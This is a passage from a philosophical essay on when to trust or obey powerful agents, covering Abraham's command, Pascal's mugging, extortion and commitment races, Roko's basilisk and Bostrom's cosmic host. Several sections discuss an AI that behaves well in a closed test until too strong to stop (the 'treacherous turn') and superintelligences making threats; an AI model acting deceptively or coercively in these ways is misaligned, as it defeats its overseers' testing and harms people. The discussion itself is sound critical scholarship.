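Abraham is confident that Isaac will survive because God promised him descendants. But the promise came from the same voice as the order to kill Isaac, so any reason to doubt the voice is also a reason to doubt the promise.

### How far the order should lower his trust

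Suppose, for illustration, that Abraham thinks there is a 90% chance that the voice comes from a good source and a 10% chance that it comes from a deceiver or an illness. Suppose also that a good source would give an order like this one time in 1,000, and a deceiver or an illness one time in ten.

If 10,000 people were in Abraham's position, 9,000 would have a good source, and nine of those would hear the order. The other 1,000 would be listening to a deceiver or suffering from an illness, and 100 of those would hear it. Only nine of the 109 people who heard the order would have a good source, so Abraham's trust should fall from 90% to about 8%.

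The answer depends mostly on the assumption that a bad source is 100 times as likely as a good one to give the order. If both kinds of source gave it a tenth as often, the answer would be the same. The table shows how the answer changes if a bad source still gives the order one time in ten but the other assumptions vary.

| How often a good source would give the order | Trust afterwards, starting at 90% | Trust afterwards, starting at 99% |
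|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

A good record could raise Abraham's starting trust. The voice had correctly predicted that Sarah would have a son. Suppose a good source's surprising advice is right nine times in ten, and a bad source's is right five times in ten. If Abraham has received ten surprising pieces of advice and all were correct, he should still be about 97% sure after the order that the source is good.

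But a patient deceiver would give good advice until it had won his trust. Suppose the original 10% was split evenly between the chance of an illness and the chance of such a deceiver, whose advice is right as often as a good source's. A long record would then make illness very unlikely but do nothing to rule out the deceiver. After the order, Abraham's trust would be only about 15%. And a source that has been right about harvests and births has not shown that it is right about when to kill people. Earlier orders that looked seriously wrong but turned out to be right would be better evidence.

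Even if Abraham is 97% sure that the order comes from a good source, that may not be enough to justify obeying it. If a hundred fathers were that sure and all of them obeyed, about three would kill a child because of a deceiver or an illness. Some of the others might also be wrong to go through with it, because a good source might give the order only as a test. A mistaken refusal is easier to correct than a mistaken killing, since a good source can repeat the order or explain it, and an almighty one does not need Abraham's help to end Isaac's life.

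### When the reasons are beyond us

Someone who thinks Abraham should obey can challenge the figure of one in 1,000, because it reflects Abraham's own idea of what a good being would do, and he believes the source understands far more than he does. A small child who knows nothing about vaccines might wrongly think that loving parents would almost never hold her down while a stranger stuck a needle in her arm. A far wiser mind would sometimes say things that look wrong to us, and if it never did, we would have much less to learn from it.

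This is a good reason not to set the figure at zero, but it does not show how high the figure should be. Some philosophers of religion, called sceptical theists, think we are in no position to say. Danaher explains their view in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. They are responding to the argument that a good and almighty God would not allow suffering that serves no greater good. William Rowe's example is a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Rowe infers that its suffering is probably pointless because it seems pointless. Sceptical theists reject that inference. Michael Bergmann, for instance, argues that we have no good reason to think that the goods and evils we know about are representative of all that exist.

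If this is right, Abraham cannot say how often a good source would order him to kill his son. It could be anywhere from never to always, so his trust in the source after the order could be anywhere from 0% to about 99%. That removes Kant's reason for rejecting the order, but it does not give Abraham a reason to obey.

The same scepticism applies to everything else the source says. Danaher cites Erik Wielenberg's argument that if God may have reasons we cannot grasp for allowing terrible suffering, he may also have such reasons for lying to us. Geach would not trust revelations from a god who had no objection to lying, and a sceptical theist seems unable to rule out that God is like that. So Abraham could not rely on the promise that he would have descendants through Isaac, or even on the blessing afterwards.

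Sceptical theism could also affect how we treat other people. Danaher imagines finding a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding and close to death. Obviously you should help. But if the child's suffering might serve some good beyond your understanding, calling an ambulance may prevent that good. Scott Sehon concludes that sceptical theism leads to moral paralysis. Its defenders deny this, and Danaher does not decide who is right.

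Danaher compares sceptical theism with an argument in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom objects to the proposal that we test an advanced AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaves well. He argues that a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, which he calls a "treacherous turn". Sceptical theists deny that we can infer that an evil is pointless from the fact that it seems so, and Danaher reads Bostrom as rejecting the same kind of inference about an AI that seems safe.

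Writing in 2015, Danaher thinks this could count either for or against Bostrom. It may lead to absurdity, because we would have to suspect that IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson was secretly biding its time. Or it may mean we should be even more worried than Bostrom is, and shut down all AI research. Danaher does not choose between these two conclusions.

The comparison is useful, but I think Bostrom's argument is stronger than the sceptical theists'. We can understand why an AI that wanted to be released would behave well during a test, and why a patient deceiver would give Abraham good advice. Good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions, though not worthless, and we can still estimate how much weaker. Sceptical theists appeal to reasons we cannot describe at all, so we have nothing to base an estimate on.

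When the two arguments are combined, nothing a source does can count as evidence for or against trusting it, because its good behaviour may be a trick and its terrible orders may have reasons beyond our understanding. Abraham would then remain 90% sure of the voice whatever it told him to do. But he could not have had a good reason to be 90% sure in the first place, because that confidence had to come from something the voice had said or done.

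Abraham can accept that a wiser being may have reasons he would never think of and still ask why it has told him so little. A wise source would know that its order sounded exactly like one that came from a deceiver or an illness. If it was good and wanted him to obey, it would have a strong reason to explain itself or give him evidence he could check. The wiser it is, the better it should be at this, so the lack of either is a further reason for doubt. It might withhold an explanation to test him, but then it would not want Isaac dead. If the voice was God's and Abraham refused, his mistake would come from taking proper care over his son's life, and it is hard to see why a good God would blame him for that.

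## Threats from agents whose powers cannot be checked

The voice Abraham heard had correctly predicted that Sarah would have a son, but a stranger in an alley who claims magic powers has no such record. Most people would walk away from him. Yet according to a widely held theory of rational choice, they should give him what he asks for if he promises a large enough reward or threatens a great enough harm.

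### Pascal's mugging

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Expected value theory ranks options by this total. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, a guide to the debate, compares a charity that is certain to save one person with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second charity saves ten lives in expectation, so the theory ranks it higher, although it will probably save nobody.

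In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for enormous numbers, 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger again.

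The stranger is almost certainly lying. But Yudkowsky points out that even if the probability that he is telling the truth were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3↑↑↑↑3 would still give roughly 3↑↑↑↑3.

On a standard way of making Occam's razor precise, the probability of a threat can shrink far more slowly than the number of victims grows. A hypothesis starts out half as probable for every extra bit of information it takes to describe it. Suppose the stranger states the number of victims in Knuth's up-arrow notation, and adding an arrow takes ten more bits. The story becomes about 1,000 times less likely, but the number of victims can jump from 7.6 trillion (3↑↑3) to a number nobody could ever write out in full (3↑↑↑3).

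Yudkowsky would not pay, and says he would sooner question his grasp of rationality. He worried that an AI would do the calculation faithfully and have no such doubts, so a far-fetched threat could override all its other reasoning.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells the story as a dialogue between Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to bring back many times the contents of Pascal's wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. When Pascal refuses, the mugger claims to have powers from the Seventh Dimension and to be able to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, which Bostrom calls 1 Util, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. At Pascal's odds, that promise is worth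 100 Utils, so paying leaves him 99 Utils ahead in expectation. He can find no flaw in the mathematics, and he hands over his wallet.

Pascal risks only his own interests, but anyone who refuses Yudkowsky's stranger risks other people's lives. So if expected value theory is right, keeping the money is imprudent in Bostrom's story and morally wrong in Yudkowsky's. The argument about threats began with the premise that the source can give refusal very bad consequences. These stories seem to show that the argument works without that premise, as long as the victim admits that the source might have this power.

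### Ways to keep the wallet

Pascal tells the mugger that he puts no upper limit on the value of happy days. Suppose instead that no amount of extra life could be worth more than a million Utils to him. The mugger's best possible offer would then be worth a ten-billionth of a Util, and Pascal could keep his money.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show the harm this can do. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 99.9%. Then he offers 100 years at about 99.8%, and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by a thousandth. After 50,000 swaps you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and you die that night. If you had put a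 limit on the value of extra years, you would have stopped swapping at some point. But you would also, at some point, refuse to take a 0.1% greater risk of dying for any number of extra years.

A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to accept when the harm falls on others. If the stranger had already killed enough people to come close to the limit, killing another billion would make things almost no worse, even though a billion more people would lose their lives.

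Early in Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal also replies that the mugger is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar general rule, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* calls a leverage penalty. If one person can decide the fate of N others, hardly anyone is in that position, so you should start by assuming that your chance of being that person is only about one in N. If the stranger threatens 1,000 times as many people, his story becomes 1,000 times less likely, and the expected number of deaths stays the same.

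Yudkowsky objects that this penalty could make us dismiss claims we should take seriously. Even if the stranger rearranged the stars to spell your name, the penalty for a claim about 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would be so large that you should still assume you were hallucinating, and nothing he could show you would change your mind. Yudkowsky had noticed a similar problem with penalising hypotheses that would take a lot of computing to simulate, which might force someone to conclude that the galaxies are little lights on a painted backdrop.

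Pascal could also ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some cutoff, but small risks add up. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and a driver who speeds past a school has a one-in-two-million chance of killing a child. Each driver could ignore that risk, but ten million such drivers would kill about five children. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) adds that people are already too quick to treat small probabilities as zero. In one experiment it cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

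Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, thinks we may ignore the mugger because his story is outlandish, but that its low probability alone would not justify ignoring him. He compares the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. If you give her your pocket change, she will release the medicine should it snow in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but not the mugger. Snow in Los Angeles would be a freak event in the world as we know it, but magic from another dimension would mean that we had badly misunderstood the world. He proposes that a rational person may ignore outcomes that are possible only if a theory she hardly believes turns out to be true.

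This matches how most people would react, but some muggers don't need to claim magical powers. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger asks for a pint in a pub and relies on plausible claims that everyday actions might, with infinitesimal probability, affect humanity's long-term future. Kaczmarek argues that muggers who start with something ordinary can't keep raising the stakes forever, because there is a limit to what one person could realistically do.

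Kaczmarek's proposal has a more serious problem when the agent making the threat is far more capable than we are, because that agent's true claims are the ones most likely to sound outlandish. Someone in 1900 would have had to rethink their physics to believe that a single bomb could flatten a city. On Kaczmarek's view, they could have ignored a threat to drop such a bomb, at least until they saw some evidence.

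Bostrom's mugger gives no evidence of his powers, although if he had them he could easily create one of the thousand quadrillion happy days he promises. He also says that he can produce any sum of money, so it is odd that he needs 10 livres. He explains that Pascal's currency is worth a lot in the Seventh Dimension. All this should make Pascal more suspicious. But if Pascal follows expected value theory and still gives the mugger's promise some chance of being true, the mugger can offset any drop in that probability by promising more.

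Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, therefore try to offset the mugger's promise with an opposite possibility. They adapt an old objection to Pascal's wager, that for every god who rewards believers there could be another who rewards only atheists. Likewise, for every being who would reward Pascal for paying, there may be another, no less likely, who would reward him for keeping his wallet. But the two possibilities have to balance exactly, because with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, the slightest imbalance would determine whether to pay. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asks why refusing should make the deaths more likely than paying would, and another replies that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

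### Is it irrational to refuse?

Philosophers call the view behind the mugging "fanaticism." It holds that however good a sure thing is, and however tiny the chance of winning a prize, that chance is better than the sure thing if the prize is large enough. Philosophers usually read Bostrom's dialogue as a reason to reject this view, but Wilkinson defends fanaticism.

One of his arguments works like the devil's offers. It assumes that a big enough increase in the prize can always make up for a very slight drop in its probability, and that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Applied step by step, these assumptions imply that a minuscule chance of a large enough prize is better than the certainty of a smaller one, so anyone who rejects fanaticism has to give up one of them.

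Another argument applies if we avoid fanaticism by assuming a limit on how good the world as a whole can be. An extra happy life then adds less value when the world is already close to the limit, and how close it is depends partly on how well people lived thousands of years ago. So whether we should take a gamble today could depend on what archaeologists find in an ancient Egyptian tomb, which seems absurd. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* has since defended an argument of this kind against objections from Russell and Goodsell.

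Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that the St Petersburg game creates a problem for fanatics too. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The player wins two happy days if this takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. Each possibility adds one day to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), which is therefore infinite, even though every prize is finite. So a fanatic who goes by expected value will prefer a new game to any prize she wins. If she wins 64 days, she will give them up and pay a small fee to play again. She knows before the first toss that she will do this whatever she wins, so she is certain to pay a fee to swap her game for another that is no better.

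People who reject every long shot have a different problem. Suppose a woman always prefers one extra year of happy life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of anything else. She holds a ticket in a lottery with a million equally likely numbers, each of which would win her a million years. She should agree to take a million years off the prize for number 1 in return for adding one year to every prize. She should make the same trade for number 2, and so on for every number. After a million trades, each of which seemed to be an improvement, every prize has lost a million years and gained a million, so she is back where she started.

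Tarsney concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to long shots and rules out only the most extreme versions of fanaticism and its opposite. If he is right, Pascal is not irrational to keep his wallet. Tarsney is mainly concerned with moral decisions, so the same should apply to someone who refuses Yudkowsky's stranger. This does not show that people must refuse, and Kaczmarek also leans towards letting them pay the mugger if they want to.

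The mugger is trying to get something, but these arguments treat him like a lottery. In the online discussion *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, one defender of fanaticism accepts the wager in moral cases but suspects that we can avoid the mugging, because it requires another agent acting strategically. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argues that if big enough numbers can sway you, anyone can control you by making some up, and people will find out that this works.

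### Threats that depend on a prediction

Suppose a threatener demands something worth 10 to him and 10 to his victim. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he loses 5 and she loses 100. Let c be the chance that she complies, and assume that he always punishes a refusal. His expected gain is 10c − 5(1 − c), which is positive only if c is greater than one third. If he thinks she is less likely than that to comply, he does better not to threaten her.

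Once he has threatened her, she loses 10 if she gives in and 100 if she refuses, which seems to favor giving in. But he may have threatened her only because he could tell she would give in. Suppose a share q of threateners will threaten everyone and punish every refusal. Athens may have been one of these, since its envoys worried that sparing Melos would make them look weak. The rest can tell in advance who will comply, and they threaten only those people.

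If someone always complies, every threatener she meets will threaten her, and she will lose 10 each time. If she always refuses, only the indiscriminate ones will threaten her, and she will lose an average of 100q per encounter. Refusing is therefore better when q is below 10%.

| Share of threateners who threaten everyone (q) | Average loss if she always complies | Average loss if she always refuses |
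|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 5% | 10 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 |

Volokh's argument about arsonists also relied on incentives, but it concerned future crimes. Here, being someone who refuses can protect the victim even if she only ever meets one threatener.

Decision theorists disagree about what she should do if a threat arrives anyway. According to causal decision theory, she should consider only the effects of her choice. Her choice can't change a prediction the threatener has already made, so she should pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes rival theories on which she should also consider how her choice is linked to his prediction. On these theories, she has a reason to refuse if people who refuse receive fewer threats. An "updateless" agent goes further and follows the policy that looked best before any threat arrived, so it may disregard evidence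 that this threat is credible. Decision theorists who favour such theories therefore often advise ignoring threats.

The case for refusing depends heavily on how well the threatener predicts who will comply. Suppose complying means a loss of 10, punishment means a loss of 100, and 5% of threateners threaten everyone. If the other threateners predict perfectly, refusers lose 5 on average and compliers lose 10. If they misjudge one person in twenty, they leave some compliers alone and threaten and punish some refusers. The average loss is then 9.75 for refusers and about 9.5 for compliers, so complying is slightly better.

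The advice also depends on how much harm the threatener can do. If the victim would lose 1,000 from the punishment instead of 100, refusing is the better policy only when q is below 1%. If she would lose a million, q has to be below one in 100,000. So we have more reason to refuse a far more capable agent if it predicts us well, but less if it can do us enormous harm.

With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even the faintest chance that the stranger would punish every refusal is too high for someone who follows expected value theory. A policy of refusing therefore doesn't protect her from Pascal's mugging, unless paying would attract more muggers than she could pay.

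### Commitment races

I have assumed that the threatener will punish a refusal, but once the victim has refused, punishing her leaves him 5 worse off and may gain him nothing. If he cares only about the consequences and nobody else is watching, he won't bother, and a victim who knows this can ignore him. Both therefore need a way to commit themselves in advance, he to punishing and she to refusing. Whoever does this first, and lets the other see it, has the advantage. If he has already built a machine that will automatically punish any refusal, it is too late for her to deter him by committing to refuse.

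Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, warns that agents who choose purely by consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can end in disaster. In the threat game, if the threatener and his target each commit before learning what the other has done, she refuses, he punishes her, and both are worse off than if he had never made the threat. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, which is about artificial superintelligence, suggested that an agent could protect itself by committing before it simulated its opponent. In April 2025 its author added that the argument might have a fatal flaw.

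According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, it is unclear what should happen even between two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee that the target will refuse and drop the threat, or the target might foresee that the threatener has committed to punishing her and give in.

The same essay reports an argument that the worse predictor has the advantage. If a woman had firmly resolved to refuse a superintelligence's demands, and it could read her mind, it would see that threatening her was pointless. She could not read its mind, so it would have trouble convincing her that it had bound itself to punish her for refusing. The argument works only if she really would refuse. Few people know what they would do if someone threatened their children, and a superintelligence might be able to predict it better than they could.

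Victims can also discourage threats by retaliating. In an example from the essay, Alice can press a button that destroys all $10,000 of Bob's money and costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. As in the game above, her threat pays only if the chance that Bob gives in is above one third. If Bob has a button that would cost Alice another $2,000, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers, that chance has to be above 71%. Retaliation is of little help against an agent so powerful that nobody can hurt it.

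### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a discussion site founded by Yudkowsky. Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it, because fear of punishment might lead people to build it sooner. The threat could work only on people who had thought of it, so the post seemed to endanger anyone who read it. Yudkowsky deleted it and banned the topic for several years, which helped to make it famous. People named the argument Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and some readers found it very distressing. Yudkowsky later said that he had not believed the argument, but was appalled that someone who thought an idea could harm its readers would publish it.

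The AI in Roko's basilisk does not exist yet and has made no threat, so people who worry about the threat have to imagine it themselves. Once the AI existed, punishing people could not make anyone build it sooner, so it would have no reason to punish them unless it had somehow committed itself to doing so. Nobody in 2010, when the idea was posted, could check whether it would punish anyone. If people ignore such threats, an AI gains nothing by being the kind that carries them out. One can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes the people who did help to build it.

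### When to ignore a threat

A person can refuse to comply with a threat and still take it seriously. Most bomb threats are hoaxes, but bombs are ordinary things, and when a caller says there is one in a railway station, the police can check by searching the building while passengers wait an hour. The stranger in the alley offers nothing to check, and his threat seems serious only because it involves a huge number, which he could have made as large as he liked. If he could easily prove his powers and doesn't, the sensible response is to walk away, and to take him seriously only if he then does something like move the stars.

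When the threatener clearly has the power to carry out a threat, his motive for making it matters more. If a gang studies its targets and picks the ones who will pay, everyone else has a reason to be known for refusing. A policy of refusing threats might have served the Melians well against most enemies, but it could not deter Athens, which wanted to make an example of anyone who defied it.

The Melian leaders were also risking their children's lives by refusing. Someone who risks only her own money can reasonably resolve never to pay and accept an occasional loss. If other people would suffer the punishment, she needs much better evidence that refusing will deter the threatener.

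## Bostrom's argument for respecting a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that beings far more powerful than us probably exist, that they may have norms, and that we would have moral and prudential reasons to respect those norms, especially when we build AI. The beings in his argument have not asked anyone for anything. The paper is a draft in outline form, and Bostrom does not claim to have covered everything relevant to what we should do.

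### What the host is

Bostrom defines the cosmic host as the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements "dominate at the largest scale", meaning across everything that exists. Its members might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences or gods. If we live in a computer simulation, they might include whoever is running it.

Bostrom thinks there probably is a host because one could exist in several ways. If our world is a simulation, someone runs it. If the universe is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations, even if none is close enough for us to see. Some theories in physics predict a vast number of other universes. A god or a superintelligence we build later would also count as a host.

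The claim that a host exists is less outlandish than it sounds, but only because the definition is so broad. It covers both a programmer who could switch us off tonight and a civilisation too far away ever to reach us. Cannon (2024) is a religious transhumanist, who hopes that technology will make people superhuman. His *God the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* restates Bostrom's conclusions with "God" in place of "cosmic host". The conclusions still make sense, which suggests that Cudworth's objection to Hobbes, that power alone does not give a being any claim on our obedience, may apply here too.

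The host may not control everything. Distance may keep it out of some regions, or it may hold back on purpose. Bostrom compares this restraint to that of parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would not inject the child with a serum to guarantee it. The host could still influence us by making its treatment of things we care about depend on how it expects us to act, or by dealing with us later, when we meet it or build a superintelligence that joins it.

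### From a host to norms

Bostrom thinks the host's members could come to share norms in several ways. Their values might converge as they become wiser or rely on similar AI advisers. Those that meet could make agreements, as countries do. Others might cooperate without meeting, by predicting one another's choices.

For any of this to give us reasons that we can act on, five things have to be true.

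1. Such beings exist.
2. They reason in ways that let them coordinate.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens far from home.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons.
5. We, or an AI that we build, can find out what those preferences are.

If each of the five claims is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The second and third claims seem especially doubtful. A signal takes about 2.5 million years to reach the nearest large galaxy, so distant civilisations can hardly negotiate, and they can predict one another only if they think in similar ways. Some of them may not care what happens elsewhere.

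The fourth claim matters most here because it is the step from facts about powerful beings to reasons for us. Bostrom offers three possible moral grounds for it and one prudential ground. The most ambitious of the moral grounds depends on a theory of what morality is.

### Morality as a hierarchy of norms

Bostrom sketches such a theory in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022). He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the text was "not a proper paper" but more like thinking notes, and that he tends to hold several views at once.

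On this theory, morality begins with people learning to predict what will make others angry with them. Groups settle on norms by open or tacit agreement, and powerful or prestigious members have more say. A society's moral norms are the pattern of what its members would condemn after slight corrections, rather than exactly what they say the norms are or what they actually condemn. If villagers shun a woman because they wrongly think she poisoned the well, she has broken no moral norm, since they would stop if someone showed them their mistake.

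Communities exist inside larger ones, as a family does within a country, and each can have its own norms. Bostrom suggests that the cosmic host may set the norms at the highest level, and he calls these norms "higher morality". Reflection has corrected human norms only a little, because people can't wait a million years for their neighbours to reflect. The host may already have done that much reflecting.

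Bostrom explains why the top level matters to us by imagining a worker with a junior and a senior manager. Only the junior manager deals with her directly, but his reactions depend partly on what the senior manager wants, so she has reason to keep track of both. Bostrom adds that members of the host may be able to affect us directly. Both points give us a reason to predict what powerful beings want. But a worker also has that reason when her senior manager wants her to falsify the accounts, and it doesn't make falsifying them right.

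### Norms as part of what morality is

On the first moral ground, which Bostrom calls constitutive, cosmic norms or idealised versions of them might be part of what makes acts right or wrong. This would close the gap, because we would then need no further moral reason to respect them.

Because the powerful have more say in making norms, Bostrom asks whether his theory comes too close to what the Athenian envoys told the Melians, that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". He replies that norms protecting the weak can still arise. For instance, an elite faction may offer ordinary people a deal to win their support against a rival, or people who care about the weak may use their influence to help them. Higher morality might also require some care for the weak.

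These are reasons to hope that the host's norms are kind. But the constitutive view seems to imply that if the host's members had agreed that they could do whatever they liked to beings like us, they would do no wrong by doing it. Clarke's case of the almighty devil is as much a problem for this view as it was for Hobbes.

Bostrom also replies that "wrong" may work like "water", which means H₂O when we use it, even if we are describing a world where people use the word for something else. If so, people in another world who had adopted the norm that might makes right would be using a different concept, and cruelty to the weak would still be wrong in our sense.

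The constitutive ground still fails despite this reply. If "wrong" refers to slightly corrected human norms, the host's norms are as irrelevant to what is wrong as that other world's norms. If it refers to the host's actual norms, those norms might be cruel, and settling what the word means does not rule that out.

A better defence starts from Bostrom's remark that one could refuse to count a rule as moral if it fell far short of serving morality's purpose, which is roughly to help different parties get along. This test might exclude a rule that let the strong torment the weak, although such a rule could help the strong get along with one another. But anyone who uses the test is judging the host's norms by a standard that humans can apply for themselves.

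### The passenger, the guest and the immigrant

Bostrom's second moral ground is that we may have ordinary moral reasons to go along with what others want, even if cosmic norms are not part of morality. He gives three examples. If everyone else in your sleeping compartment on a train has asked to keep the window open, you may have reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. A guest may have reason to follow the house rules, even odd ones. A new immigrant may have reason to obey a mildly harmful law that she had no part in making, even if nobody would catch her breaking it.

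Most people would agree about all three cases, so this ground is much less controversial than the first, but the reasons in those cases do not come from anyone's superiority.

On the train, you are stronger than the other passengers, but you give way about the window because they share the compartment, have to sleep in it, and have told you what they want. If the host is like those passengers, it has the same reason to respect our wishes. A civilisation that we can never reach is more like a passenger in another carriage whose wish that you not read a certain novel has little claim on you, even if he cares deeply.

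A guest owes her host something because the house belongs to the host and she chose to come in. We did not choose to enter the cosmos and cannot leave it. A simulator might claim to own our world because it made it, much as Swinburne thinks God does, but a distant civilisation could not make that claim. An immigrant usually chose to come too, but she also owes something because she benefits from the laws that other people obey. We may owe something similar to beings whose restraint protects us, though we would need some reason to think that they exist.

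All three duties also have limits. Bostrom has in mind laws that are mildly harmful, and a guest may leave the table if the host tells her to hit her child. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) describes aliens who value civilisations for their own sake and might destroy ours to protect the others if they doubted that we could change. If they were right that we were dangerous, we would have a strong reason to change, but nothing in Bostrom's examples suggests that we would have to help them destroy us.

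This ground works best for acts that would really affect others, such as sending out machines to seize stars that somebody else relies on. We would have to consider their interests, as we should with weaker beings. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) reports that most authors who have asked whether we need a more cosmic moral code think we don't need an entirely new morality. The train compartment example supports their view, since it illustrates a familiar duty.

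### Whether the host knows better

Bostrom's third ground applies if moral truths do not depend on what anyone agrees to or wants. He argues that the host would then be more likely than we are to know them, so we should mostly defer to its opinions as far as we can work them out. He asks why our species, with its peculiar evolution and troubled history, should judge morality better than the average member of the host, which far surpasses us in almost every other field of knowledge. He had earlier proposed a similar principle of epistemic deference towards a superintelligence.

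This is the argument about advice applied to a cosmic host, and its first premise is that the source is reliable on the question at hand. The radiologist could check a program's past reports against later scans, but nobody has checked the host's moral opinions against anything. Skill in physics or engineering does not show that those opinions are reliable.

Beings belong to the host because their preferences dominate, and some may dominate because they were ruthless. *Too Damned Quiet?* (2011) doubts that advanced aliens would respect other cultures, since everything alive has presumably evolved to compete for resources. That doubt is reasonable, but the same presumption covers humans, so someone who distrusts the host's moral views because of their origin should also have some distrust of her own.

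A more practical difficulty is that the host has told us nothing, and Bostrom acknowledges that we might learn its moral opinions only through our own moral thinking. Suppose that a moral question has two possible answers and that the host is right 95% of the time, but we can guess its answer only 60% of the time. If our guesses are equally good whether or not the host is right, following them will make us right 59% of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40). Someone who is right 70% of the time on her own should trust herself unless she can guess the host's answer correctly more than 72% of the time.

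Bostrom's practical suggestions are modest enough to withstand this objection. He recommends imagining how a dispute looks to someone with no stake in it, or what moral views creatures with a different evolutionary origin might reach. He also suggests keeping our options open until we can hear from the host or come closer to knowing as much as it does. These suggestions take possible opinions into account, and they could help correct our biases even if there were no host.

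### What the host might do to us

The simpler, prudential ground is that if what happens to us depends on whether we follow cosmic norms, we have a self-interested reason to follow them. The strength of this reason depends on who the host is. A simulator could end our world or give us an afterlife. A civilisation in another universe could not affect us directly. It could matter only if it predicted how we would act and, because of that prediction, influenced something else we cared about, as in the earlier cases of threats between agents that model each other.

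In any of these cases, the host must also know or predict what we do, care about it, and treat us better if we conform. But an experimenter might have built our world to see what a civilisation does without guidance, and might be disappointed if we tried to please her. Bostrom allows that a simulation's purpose might require the simulator not to interfere.

In *Base Camp*, Bostrom says that if cosmic cooperation has even a small chance of working, it seems well worth some investment. This reasoning could easily turn into Pascal's mugging, a problem he leaves to future research. But his own example requires little effort. He thinks one good reason to rescue a bumblebee that has strayed into your house is to cooperate with "the great unknown", and he denies that this commits you to spending your life on bees. A tiny chance that someone is watching may justify opening a window. It would not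 make you blameworthy for leaving the window shut, although the harm to the bee might.

### The charge of arrogance

Bostrom thinks it may be wrong, as well as unwise, to care only about humans and other life on Earth, or to insist that our own norms prevail at all costs. He compares the first attitude to selfishness and the second to the arrogance of someone who tramples on social norms because of his own convictions. He adds that both attitudes would arguably be worse in our case, because our status is inferior to the host's.

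The charge of selfishness is fair if other beings exist and our actions affect them. Ignorance of them would not always excuse us. Settlers who never asked whether anyone lived on the land they were taking would be at fault, like Smith's doctor who never read his medical journal.

It is much less clear that our inferior status makes our attitude worse. If it means we know less, we should be less confident, and a beginner who ignores every expert does seem more arrogant than an expert who ignores one. But if it means we are weaker, our attitude seems less arrogant. Hardly anyone thinks the Melians were the arrogant ones when they insisted on their independence against Athens, a far stronger city.

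The charge also applies only to people who would impose their norms regardless of the consequences. Someone who acts on her own moral judgment but is willing to listen is doing what Bostrom recommends, at least if nobody has contacted her yet.

### Unknown, divided or imposed

Bostrom argues that we can at least guess what cosmic norms require, in reply to the possible objection that we have no idea. He guesses that we should avoid harming things the host is likely to care about, support cooperation that benefits everyone, and be modest and willing to learn. He also suggests that we should gather resources and later place them under the control of cosmic norms. Most of these guesses repeat what people already believe on other grounds. The guess about resources is more distinctive, and we have the least reason to believe it.

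*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests looking for evidence in what older societies do not do. They don't seem to have colonised everything or built civilisations that use the energy of a whole galaxy, so perhaps we should not aim to either. This assumes that such societies exist and have progressed morally, but we would see the same lack of activity if they did not exist.

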